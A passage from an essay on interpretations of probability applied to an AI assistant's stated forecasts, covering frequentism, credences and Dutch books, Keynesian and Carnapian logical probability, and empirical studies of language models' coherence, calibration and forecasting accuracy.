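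The line between probabilities and quasi-probabilities is also somewhat blurred. Vervoort counts weather forecasts as probabilities because the climate changes slowly and the records are large, and says that the acceptable margin depends on the standards of the field. Elections fall between the weather and the dictator example, since there have been hundreds of them, but under conditions that are only roughly similar. A forecaster who accepts a margin of 5 points might well claim a probability for the class of 400 elections, though still not for this election.

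Vervoort also claims to solve the reference class problem immediately, by making every probability relative to a well-defined experiment. In one of his examples, Bob knows only that one bus passes each hour, so he puts the probability of catching one in the next five minutes at 5/60, or about 8%. Alice, watching from a tower, can see a bus coming and puts the probability near 100%. According to Vervoort, they don't disagree, because they are describing different experiments. But if Bob could phone Alice, he would surely use her number instead of his own. Vervoort's definitions don't explain why he should, because they give a probability to each kind of observation but none to the bus Bob is waiting for.

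Vervoort's reply about imaginary repetitions is stronger. Physicists define an electric field by the force that would act on a small charge placed there, and nobody objects that the charge is imaginary, so imaginary trials should be acceptable too. This seems fair for coins and gases. But physicists can calculate the force from a theory tested elsewhere, and no comparable theory predicts how repeated runs of an election would turn out.

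Vervoort thinks propensities don't help either. He sees no relevant difference between the probability that this atom decays and the probability that this die shows a six. For him, both statements are loose ways of describing what happens in many trials. If he is right, reading 72% as a physical chance amounts to reading it as a frequency, and the election still has no probability of its own.

### What the plant has and the election lacks

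The frequency reading works better for the chemical plant. Plants run every year, many of them are physically similar, and engineers know a good deal about why they fail. In the invented records, the 4% rate for old chlorine plants comes from 2,500 plant-years. Its standard error is about 0.4 percentage points if accidents are independent and the underlying rate hasn't changed. New safety rules could make the older records a poor guide to current risk.

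But the plant in the example also failed its last inspection. Suppose the records for old chlorine plants that had failed an inspection cover only 60 plant-years, with six accidents. The rate is 10%, and a long-run rate anywhere from about 4% to 20% could easily have produced it. The class could be narrowed further than it could for the election, but again too few cases remain to pin down the rate. An insurer that covers hundreds of old chlorine plants can set its premiums by the 4% rate for the whole class, because it doesn't matter to the insurer which plant has the accident. The neighbour who asked the assistant lives near only one of those plants, and so has good reason to ask about its inspection.

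An assistant can use frequencies to make claims that are already true or false, such as "old chlorine plants had a serious accident in 4% of the 2,500 plant-years on record" or "governing parties won 60% of 400 past elections". Users can check both claims and object to the choice of class. But if the assistant then reads this month's polls and uses its judgment to raise the 60% to 72%, the frequencies can't justify the change. The 72% wasn't calculated from any class of elections, although someone could still count how often the assistant's 72% forecasts come true.

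## Could the number be the system's degree of belief?

When an assistant reads the polls and raises a 60% base rate to 72%, it is using judgment. On the belief reading, the 72% reports or expresses the resulting credence, or degree of belief, so it does not have to be derived from a class of past elections. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed this view separately in the 1920s and 1930s. Because nobody can observe a degree of belief directly, both used betting to measure it.

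If a ticket pays $1 when the governing party wins and nothing otherwise, its fair price for someone whose credence in a win is 0.72 is 72 cents. They would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket at that price, but they should want to buy at 60 cents and sell at 80 cents. De Finetti defined a person's probability as this price and denied that any other kind of probability exists, including a physical chance of the governing party winning.

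A betting price can misstate someone's degree of belief, because some people dislike gambling and a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ramsey showed how to work out a person's beliefs and values together from a large enough set of choices. The betting price is a simple version of that idea, and it's good enough for small stakes.

### A sure loss

A person's prices don't have to match anyone else's, but they do have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a system gives a 72% probability that the governing party wins and, in another conversation, a 35% probability that it doesn't. If those are its prices, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.07. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so the system loses 7 cents whoever wins. If it had given 72% and 20%, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from it for 92 cents and collect $1.

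A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side. A bookmaker can also make one against someone who breaks the rule for conditional probabilities. Suppose the assistant that gave 75% to "leads in the final polls" and 60% to "leads and wins" gives 70% for a win given a lead, when the rule requires 80%. The bookmaker then makes three trades at the assistant's prices. The conditional ticket costs 70 cents, pays $1 if the party leads and wins, and refunds the price if the party doesn't lead.

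| Bookmaker's trade | Party leads and wins | Party leads but doesn't win | Party doesn't lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a $1 ticket on "leads and wins" for $0.60 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |
| Buy the conditional ticket for $0.70 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 | $0 |
| Buy a ticket paying $0.70 on "leads" for $0.525 | +$0.175 | +$0.175 | −$0.525 |
| Total | +$0.075 | +$0.075 | +$0.075 |

De Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that guarantees them a loss (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026, *Dutch Books for Language Models*). The Dutch book argument adds the premise that it's irrational to have prices that guarantee a loss, and concludes that rational credences obey the rules of probability.

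The loss is better understood as a symptom of contradictory probabilities, which would remain even if an assistant, having no money, refused to bet. A ticket on a win is worth exactly $1 minus the value of a ticket on the opposite outcome. The system that gives 72% and 35% therefore values the same thing at both 72 cents and 65 cents, depending on how someone describes it.

### Credence and known chance

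Coherence alone permits many different credences. David Lewis, who was more willing than de Finetti to talk about chances, proposed a further rule, the Principal Principle. Roughly, if you know that the chance of an event is *x*, and you have no other information about how it will turn out, your credence should be *x*. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. The condition about other information is needed because someone who has seen the coin land shouldn't keep a credence of 0.5.

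Under Lewis's rule, when you are unsure of the chance, your credence should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely you think each one is. The assistant calculated its 4% for the plant with the unknown valve this way, so 4% is the credence the rule requires, even though it can't be the plant's physical chance.

The rule helps less with the election, because a forecaster who spreads credence over many possible chances needs a reason outside the rule for how to spread it.

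### Keeling and Street's three claims

All of this assumes that whoever states the probability has credences. People plausibly do, but it's less clear that a language model does. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about researchers who say that language models have credences.

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers who describe a model as 75% confident usually mean it literally. They consider two ways in which the phrase might be shorthand. Reading it as the probability of the next token doesn't fit how researchers use it, because they also attribute confidence about films and chemistry. Reading it as any useful number that someone can extract from the model doesn't fit the researchers' stated aims. Many of them want honest models and worry that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated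 person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real confidence that it could misreport.

This seems right about the quoted researchers, but it matters less for users, because an engineer who wants a reliable warning signal can use the number without any view about the model's mind.

Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, whereas economists often treat it as a formal summary of someone's choices. They give little weight to a model's own reports, because training on human text would produce such reports whether or not the model had credences. A better argument is that credences might be the best explanation of what models can do, such as navigating a simulated space from text commands, though learned patterns in language might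 explain that too.

Keeling and Street also discuss experiments in which a small extra network, called a probe, uses a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. The model therefore contains information about truth, but this isn't enough to show that it has credences, which come in degrees. They note that a probe could succeed even if the model had only desires, provided the strength of those desires happened to correlate with what was true.

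Keeling and Street argue that even if models have degrees of belief, the usual methods may fail to measure them. They examine the stated percentage, the share of repeated answers that agree, and the token probability. They object that a single stated percentage depends partly on chance, because software picks the tokens at random. The share of answers that agree depends on settings the user can change, such as the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Keeling and Street think that using the settings from training might avoid this distortion, but they see no positive reason to expect the resulting share to equal the model's degree of belief.

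Token probabilities have a different problem, which is that they attach to words rather than to claims, as credences do. Dixon's method of adding up the probabilities of words with the same meaning works for "yes" and "sure". But the model may also give 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", which is neither a yes nor a no, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine these into one degree of belief.

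The objection about luck looks like the weakest of these. A bathroom scale whose readings vary by a pound still measures weight, and Keeling and Street themselves accept that many repeated reports might reveal a credence. The variation is also often small. When Andrews and Sarkar put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of the answers were identical every time. The larger worry remains, because stable answers can still be wrong about the model's state.

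### Does one belief explain many answers?

Later experiments bear on the metaphysical claim, although they test a weaker notion of belief. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) based a test on this view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models three sets of 500 cases: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

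Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case. One called for a numerical probability, two for a rating or a range, and thirteen for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at given odds. They then tried to predict some of an AI model's answers from its other answers, using a statistical model that gave each case a single hidden number between 0 and 1. They interpret this number as the AI model's belief.

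This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions usually ordered a pair of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and a version with two hidden numbers did no detectably better. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also tended to act only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet, the sort of complication that made Ramsey wary of money.

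These results make it reasonable to treat a strong model's 72% as a summary of how it will answer related questions. They don't show that the model has credences in Keeling and Street's sense, since a hidden number can predict behaviour without being a mental state that causes it. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

Their work also raises the question of whose belief the number would be. They had two models reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The "system's credence" in a win may therefore belong to one conversation and be somewhat different in another conversation with the same model.

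Other tests compare the stated probability with what the model does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation, one of which is that the model uses it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues applied this idea to four medical tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

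If the stated probability contains everything the model has gathered about the patient, an observer who knows that probability shouldn't predict illness any better by also knowing the model's decision. But the decision added information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Including it reduced prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by a modest 5% or 6% for the stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception.

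In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) came closer to Ramsey's method by giving models play money. Three models bet on whether six others would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and bets under 1,000 coins about 74% of the time. The size of a bet carried information about the model's confidence, but it isn't a betting price, and a large stake doesn't show whether the model's credence was 0.9 or 0.99.

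### How coherent are the numbers?

Incoherent numbers wouldn't prove that a model lacks credences. People's credences are often incoherent, and the philosopher Williamson (2020) says that an ideally rational agent's credences are expected to obey the rules of probability. But the more incoherent the numbers are, the harder it is to say which credence any one of them stands for.

In an early test, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths at Princeton gave four models 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about English weather, such as a rainy day and a cold day, and half were about politics and society. The models, all long out of date, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. Zhu and Griffiths asked for the probability of each event, of both together, of either, and of one without the other, then combined the answers into sums that should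 equal zero. For example, the probability of rain, plus the probability of cold without rain, minus the probability of rain or cold, should be zero.

None of the models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. The errors followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people, and it would be explained if the models shifted their answers towards 50%. Suppose a model starts with coherent probabilities of 60% for rain, 20% for cold without rain and 80% for either, then moves each a fifth of the way to 50%. It will answer 58%, 26% and 74%. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 84%. This kind of hedging can therefore turn coherent judgments into incoherent answers, and Alur and colleagues found that newer models also hedge in their forecasts.

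Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models on next-day stock returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about 14 events built from those ranges, each in a separate conversation. They calculated the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee for each dollar staked. By this measure, the system that gave 72% and 35% would lose 3.5 cents. GPT-OSS-120B would lose 0.2 cents on average, and Mistral Small 3.2 would lose 20 cents.

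The better result is less reassuring because small changes in the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar found significant drops in coherence when they added a note saying that the user's phone battery was at 70%, or that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. The gut feeling had one of the largest effects. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports a related problem, that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence.

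When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. GPT-OSS-120B seems able to produce coherent probabilities when it answers the questions together. But when it answers them separately, it apparently doesn't draw each answer from one fixed set of credences, though the simplest form of the belief reading says it does. The tests covered only stock returns, so the results might be different for elections.

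In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested how coherent models are about their own factual answers. They presented the tests, called CoherenceBench, at an ICML 2026 workshop. They mainly used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking and ran smaller tests on nine other models. They measured Qwen's confidence in the three ways Keeling and Street discuss, but in their version of the token method, they asked the model whether a given answer was true or false.

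In one test the model answered each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and stated its confidence after each answer. Only one of the different answers to a question can be right, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 1. On average they added up to roughly 6. A bookmaker could charge the model about $6 for a set of bets that pays at most $1. The model was close to certain of nearly every answer right after giving it, even when it had given different answers in other runs. If each run has its own credence, every run could be coherent, but a user who asked only once would see near-certainty in an answer that the next run might contradict.

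CoherenceBench is best known for finding that models were less confident about a logically easier question 31% of the time. For example, a test might ask in which country the director of *Fight Club* was born, then ask again after revealing that the director was David Fincher. The second question leaves less to work out, so confidence shouldn't fall. The 31% figure is based on measuring confidence by how often 16 repeated answers agreed. The model's stated percentages fell only 4.9% of the time, but Matta and colleagues attribute this to nearly all of those percentages being close to 100%, which leaves little room for a fall.

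The 31% should be treated with some caution. With only 16 answers, agreement can drop by chance. The test may also be stricter than coherence requires. Someone who wrongly thinks Steven Spielberg directed the film might be sure of the director's country of birth, and could reasonably become less sure on hearing that the director was someone whose birthplace they don't know.

### Confidence and commitment

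Even if the number reflects a stable state inside the model, that state might not be a degree of belief that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash 3, on four sets of difficult factual questions. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictional user or reply "I don't know". The model was told about this choice only after it had rated its confidence.

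Kumaran scored the ratings by how often they put a random pair of answers in the right order, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ratings were only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring between 0.51 and 0.77. Their scores were 0.16 higher on average for separating answers the model later stood by from those it withheld, while token probabilities showed no such gap.

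The gap alone proves little, because a model that held back every answer it rated below some threshold would show such a gap even if its ratings were honest estimates of correctness. Kumaran took the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning and removed the part of their ratings that the token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted which answers the model would stand by, with a median score of 0.64, but its score for predicting correctness was 0.49. So part of the stated confidence reflected whether the model would stand by its answer and had little to do with whether the answer was right.

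Kumaran also probed Gemma 4's internal activity. Activity just after the model answered, before it was given the later choice, predicted that choice with a score of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with a score of about 0.66. Shifting the activity in a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers. This is the kind of causal evidence that Keeling and Street found missing, but the state it points to looks more like readiness to commit to an answer than a credence in it.

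Ramsey might not have minded, since he measured a belief by how far someone is prepared to act on it. But willingness to act also depends on what the person wants. Someone may bet on the home team out of loyalty without being any more confident that it will win. If something similar affected a model's stated 72%, the number would partly measure how ready the model was to back the governing party in front of a user.

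These results may not apply to forecasts, because the model was answering questions of fact and then stating its confidence in each answer, whereas in a forecast the percentage is itself the answer. Smolin and Wilder's cases are closer to forecasting, and in them the stated probability summarized the model's other answers well. That result is also evidence of consistency rather than truth.

### Is the 72% about the assistant or the election?

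Even if the assistant has a credence, the belief reading can seem to change the subject from the election the user asked about to the state of a computer program. If "72%" meant "my credence in a win is 0.72", an assistant that said 72% and another that said 40% wouldn't disagree, since both reports could be true. A user who replied "no, that's far too high" would be saying that the assistant was wrong about its own credence.

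The philosophers Seth Yalcin and Sarah Moss have developed a way around this problem. A person who says "it's raining" expresses a belief but describes only the weather. They think probability statements work in much the same way but express partial beliefs. On this view, "there's a 72% probability that the governing party wins" expresses a credence of 0.72 without describing anyone's credence.

One of Yalcin's arguments uses supposition. "Suppose that the party will lose but the assistant is confident that it will win" is easy to make sense of, because it describes a mistaken assistant. But "suppose that the party will lose but will probably win" sounds contradictory. If "will probably win" only described somebody's confidence, the second supposition should be as easy to make as the first.

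Yalcin and Moss differ over the details. Moss holds that what a person believes can be probabilistic. On her view, someone can believe, and even know, that a win is 72% likely without that being a belief about chances or about their own mind. On either account, the two assistants really disagree, because nobody can coherently have a credence of both 0.72 and 0.40 in the same event.

Another reply is that a credence is already a thought about probability, so expressing one says something about more than the speaker. A standard objection is that someone who knows their evidence points strongly one way, but can't tell which way, may settle on a credence near 50% while being sure that the evidence doesn't support 50%. Lennertz defends the view against this objection in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* The view matters here mainly because it would bring the belief reading closer to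 the evidence reading.

A language model may have no credence to express, a difficulty that Yalcin and Moss didn't need to consider. Their view handles this fairly well. A sentence keeps its ordinary meaning in an actor's lines or a recorded announcement, and a model's statement of "72%" can still be an invitation to adopt a credence of 0.72, whatever is happening inside the model. But the user then needs some reason to adopt that credence.

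### Deferring to a stranger's credence

Coherence doesn't give people a reason to act on the number, since 10% could be just as coherent as 72%. A stranger's credence may be coherent too, but few people would change their plans because of it.

The usual reply is that some people's credences deserve deference. Philosophers describe this with a rule much like Lewis's, but with an expert's credence in place of the chance. A user who treats an assistant as an expert about the election adopts the assistant's credence in a win on learning it. If the user started at 60% and heard 72%, they would move to 72%. People already treat weather forecasters more or less this way, without asking about their states of mind.

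Full deference makes sense only if the user has no relevant information that the expert lacks. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished experts who have more information from experts who are better at judging whatever information they are given. Suppose the plant's neighbour has learned from a worker that the owner replaced the valve. She shouldn't accept the assistant's 4%, which allowed for the old valve. But if she told the assistant about the replacement, it would answer 1%, and she could still trust that judgment.

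This gives users a practical reason to care about coherence. A user can't defer to an assistant that gives 72% for a win and 35% against, because no one can coherently adopt both numbers. Deference also loses much of its point if the assistant's number shifts with the user's own hunch, because she is then deferring partly to herself. The number may have shifted in this way when Andrews and Sarkar's prompts mentioned a gut feeling of 70%.

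An assistant's expertise about elections is a matter of fact that its credences can't establish. If one assistant gives 72% and another 55%, a user can't defer fully to both. She could compare what each read or how their earlier forecasts turned out.

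## Could the number say how strongly the evidence supports the event?

A user who gets 72% from one assistant and 55% from another might ask which figure fits the polls better. That question makes sense only if the polls support a win to some definite degree, whatever either assistant believes. The English economist Keynes (1921) built on this idea in *A Treatise on Probability*, which treats probability as a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion. This probability is 1 when the evidence proves the conclusion and 0 when the evidence rules it out, and most evidence falls in between.

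Keynes compared probability to distance. A town is three miles away only relative to some starting point, and a win is 72% probable only relative to some evidence. If next month's polls bring the figure down to 40%, this month's polls still support a win to degree 0.72. What evidence people have depends on their circumstances, but Keynes thought that how strongly that evidence supports an event is a matter of logic.

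This reading makes sense of answers that would be false as statements of physical chance, such as the 4% for the plant with the unknown valve. It also doesn't require the assistant to have credences, because a claim about what some polls support can be true or false whoever makes it.

### Dividing up the possibilities

Calculating a degree of support under this theory requires starting probabilities. One way to set them is the principle of indifference, as Keynes named it, which gives alternatives equal probabilities if there is no known reason to favour one of them. Like the classical interpretation, it gives the governing party a probability of 1/2 or 1/3, depending on how the outcomes are divided.

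Keynes showed that the rule can even contradict itself. Suppose we know nothing about the size of any country and wonder where a man lives. Under the rule, he is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. He is also as likely to live in the British Isles as in France, but the first two claims imply that he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles.

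Quantities on a continuous scale cause similar trouble. Suppose an engineer knows only that the average time between accidents at the plant is somewhere from 10 to 50 years. If every value in that range is equally probable, the average risk per year is about 4%. But the same range can be expressed as a yearly risk of 2% to 10%, and if every value in that range is equally probable, the average is 6%.

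The American physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to fix the principle by requiring equal probabilities in problems where we have the same knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this sometimes leaves only one acceptable answer. In the plant example, spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the time treats times and yearly risks alike, and gives 5% either way. This is an improvement, but the engineer still has to decide that the two descriptions should be treated equally.

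Jaynes also proposed a more general rule, to choose the most spread-out probabilities consistent with what is known. The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a related view, on which credences should match known chances and otherwise stay as close to neutral as the evidence allows. If the evidence shows only that the chance of a win is between 60% and 80%, the credence should be 60%, the value nearest to 50%. But if an engineer knows only that the plant's risk is between 1% and 7%, the same rule gives 7%. Treating the two valves as equally likely was also an attempt to be neutral, and it gave 4%.

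### Carnap's formula

Keynes doubted that every probability has a numerical value, but the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to compute how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, starting with very simple artificial languages.

A language that can describe only whether the governing party won each of three elections allows eight sequences of results. If all eight are equally probable, a win in the first election leaves the probability of a win in the third at 1/2, so nobody can learn from experience. Carnap instead gave equal weight to each possible number of wins (none, one, two or three) and divided that weight equally among the sequences with that number. Three wins in a row gets 1/4, and each of the three sequences with exactly two wins gets 1/12. The sequences that begin with a win total 1/2, and those that both begin and end with a win total 1/4 + 1/12, or 1/3. The probability of a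 win in the third election, given a win in the first, is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

Keynes had considered the same choice in a puzzle about two face-down cards from different packs. One is turned over and is black. The probability that the other is black is 1/2 if each card is equally likely to be black or red, but 2/3 if "both black", "one of each" and "both red" are equally likely. Keynes favoured the first assumption and Carnap's measure follows the second, so two leading defenders of logical probability disagreed about a simple case.

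Carnap later allowed a whole range of measures. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, and each trial has *k* possible outcomes, the probability that it occurs next time is

(*s* + λ/*k*) / (*n* + λ)

where λ is a positive number that sets how slowly the probability responds to evidence. It works like a stock of λ imaginary trials, divided equally among the outcomes. (Carnap's axioms yield this formula only for more than two outcomes, so with two it is an extra assumption.) For a party that has won 7 of 10 elections, λ = 2 gives 8/12, or about 0.67, and λ = 10 gives 12/20, or 0.60. The table adds three of the invented records from earlier, all with *k* = 2.

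| Record | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 wins in 10 elections | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| 240 wins in 400 elections | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| 100 accidents in 2,500 plant-years | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 6 accidents in 60 plant-years | 11.3% | 15.7% |

The choice of λ matters a good deal when the record is short, as it usually is for forecasters of one-off events, and hardly matters when the record is long. The evidence doesn't determine λ or *k*. With λ = 10, raising *k* from two possible winners to three lowers the probability for the party that won 7 of 10 from 60% to 52%.

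For 7 wins in 10, the formula gives a probability between 50% and 70% whatever the value of λ, so it can't give 72%. An assistant that says 72% must be using other evidence, such as polls, which this simple language can't describe. A richer language could describe them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap's probabilities depend on the language, and that many philosophers think the hope of finding a single correct language is unrealistic.

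### Does anyone perceive the relation?

Ramsey doubted that there was anything to compute. Keynes had claimed that a probability relation holds between any two propositions that don't contradict themselves. In a review of Keynes's book, Ramsey (1922) argued that no such relation holds between "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general", because they have no connection. Keynes could have given up that claim and kept the rest of the theory, since polls and elections clearly are connected. But Ramsey later objected more broadly that he couldn't perceive these relations himself and that other people disagreed about them.

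Keynes could have replied from his own book that ordinary logic also depends on direct judgement, because at some point a person just has to see that a conclusion follows from its premises. He thought it was no great extension of this ability to see that a conclusion partly follows. The reply works better for comparisons than for percentages. Nearly everyone can see that a lead in the polls supports a win more than a deficit does, but it's hard to believe anyone can see that the lead supports a win to degree 0.72 rather than 0.68.

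Timothy Williamson, another philosopher, agrees that evidence supports conclusions to some degree but denies that this is a matter of logic. The evidence may count strongly against a theory even if everyone is irrationally certain of it, so the degree of support can't be anyone's actual credence. He starts with probabilities that measure how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation, then takes the probability of each hypothesis given everything a person knows. He doesn't accept that he must define these probabilities in a way that shows how to measure them, arguing that useful theories often begin with vague notions. That may be a fair defense of the theory, but it leaves a user with no way to check whether a stated 72% is correct.

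Philosophers also disagree about whether a body of evidence permits only one rational credence. Roger White argues that if the same evidence allowed opposite conclusions, reasoning from it would be no better than taking a pill that made you believe one of them at random. His opponents reply that reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently, as two followers of Carnap would if they chose different values of λ. A moderate view seems most plausible for the election, since good polls could make a credence of 10% unreasonable while leaving both 68% and 72% reasonable.

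### What "given these polls" leaves out

Even if there is no single right answer, an assistant has good reason to present its forecast as a claim about evidence. A user can do little with "72%" except accept or reject it. If the assistant says "72%, given these six polls and last quarter's growth figures", a critic can point out that one poll predates a scandal, or that a political party paid for another.

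But the listed evidence doesn't determine the number. Suppose a party that is going to win has a 60% probability of leading in a certain poll, and a party that is going to lose has a 35% probability. The governing party leads. If its probability of winning was 60% before the poll, based on the base rate, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35), or 72%. Starting instead from the 45% base rate for parties that have been in power for over eight years would give 58%, and starting from the 74% rate for parties with the same leader as last time would give 83%. So "72% given this poll" is incomplete unless the assistant also states its starting probability, or prior.

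In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models follow Bayes' rule. The correct answer depends on the prior, so they supplied one. In one test, models had to identify fictional proteins from fictional experimental results, which kept them from relying on memory. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact answer in the simpler cases, and when they could run code, they came close even where no exact formula was available. A good assistant may therefore be able to work out what a prior and some evidence imply, but someone still has to choose the prior and decide how strongly a poll lead indicates a win.

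Real evidence can also conflict, as it does for most forecasters of a close election. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested models on conflicting evidence and found that they responded inconsistently.

### What is the assistant's evidence?

Carnap held that a person's credence should depend on their total evidence, meaning everything they are certain of. The polls an assistant lists are only a small part of what influences its answer. Much of the rest comes from its training data, which may include decades of election coverage that it can't list.

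None of the obvious ways to define the assistant's evidence works very well. It could be the documents the assistant cites, which readers can check, but the number probably reflects more than those. It could be all the training data, but nobody can check that, and the model has retained only some of it. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what they know. On that definition, a false memory of an earlier election wouldn't be evidence, though it could still change the assistant's number. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) lists inaccurate recall of past events among the main weaknesses of models as forecasters.

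The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Carnap that learning may shift someone's probabilities without making them certain of anything new. His point seems to apply to language models, since training adjusts a model's parameters slightly at each step rather than adding statements to a list.

It can also be unclear whether supplied documents affect a forecast much. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave 202 questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5. The models received none, some or all of the background information, which consisted of summaries of forecasters' comments. Neither some nor all of it significantly improved their accuracy. The summaries may have been poor, and news searches did greatly improve the Bridgewater system's forecasts. But a list of sources below a forecast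 doesn't show which of them affected it. To find out whether a source did, a user would have to remove it and ask again, preferably several times.

### Same evidence, different numbers

If evidence determined the number, systems with the same evidence should agree. Yang and colleagues come close to testing this with Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news sources and market prices for each question. They attribute differences between the forecasts to reasoning and calibration, because no model does its own searching. But the models have different training data, so their total evidence still differs.

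Copies of one model come closer to having identical evidence, and they tend to agree. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which copies that read the same documents all relied on the same misleading one. They converged on a forecast with a Brier score of 0.46, about 68 percentage points from the outcome. When the researchers gave each copy some documents the others didn't have, one copy reached a different view and used its argument to correct the group, whose score improved to 0.07. The copies' initial agreement is weak support for the idea that evidence permits only one answer, because they also tend to weigh evidence in the same way.

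Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, published a larger comparison in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). The report compares forecasts from the Metaculus community and three AI forecasters (Mantic, FutureSearch and Preseen) for events such as mass pardons by the president and defiance of court orders. For six of the questions, it also includes forecasts from a July survey of 568 political scientists.

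On 38 questions about 2027–2028, the Metaculus forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 with the median AI forecast, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On 26 questions about 2025–2026, the correlation was only 0.30. Even with a correlation of 0.88, the two forecasts for a question can differ widely, as this selection shows.

| Event | Period | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
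| White House directs agencies to target three or more prominent critics | 2027–28 | 85% | 82% | 70% | 88% |
| Murder or attempted murder of two or more judges or legislators | 2027–28 | 79% | 50% | 27% | 87% |
| President's net worth reaches four times its pre-presidency value | 2027–28 | 66% | 19% | 31% | 14% |
| Official directs law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 2027–28 | 45% | 11% | 15% | 17% |
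| Senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian executive post | 2025–26 | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% |
| A state loses its existing law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 2025–26 | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% |

The forecasters had different evidence, so these gaps don't refute the evidence reading. Preseen and FutureSearch had noticed that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, was running for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the criteria for the question about military leaders. Mantic didn't mention her in its explanation. Metaculus later resolved the question as "yes".

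The forecasts also have different dates. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June, Preseen's to 8 and 21 July, FutureSearch's to 7–27 July and the Metaculus figures to 11 August. Time alone changes the probability of an event that must happen by the end of 2026. If the risk per day is constant, a 30% probability on 16 June falls to about 23% by 11 August.

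Some forecasters also seem to have been answering different questions. Bright Line Watch traces many of the 2025–2026 gaps, including the one between 98% and 3% for the state law, to disagreement about whether something that had already happened met the resolution criteria. On the question about delaying economic statistics, forecasters similarly disagreed about whether a delay caused by a government shutdown would count.

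Forecasters can also disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently, which is harder to reconcile with the view that evidence fixes the number. To estimate how likely the Justice Department was to investigate a leading opponent of the president, a forecaster could use the base rate since Watergate or the rate in 2025–2026. Both records are public, so two forecasters could know both and still disagree about which matters more. The comparison can't show how much of the disagreement comes from such choices, because nobody gave the forecasters the same documents on the same day.

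On the question about defying a court order, the experts' adjusted forecast was close to the AI forecasters' and well below the 45% on Metaculus. Bright Line Watch had adjusted the experts' median forecasts because experts had been too pessimistic in past surveys, not because of any new evidence about court orders.

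## Could the number rest on the forecaster's record over many events?

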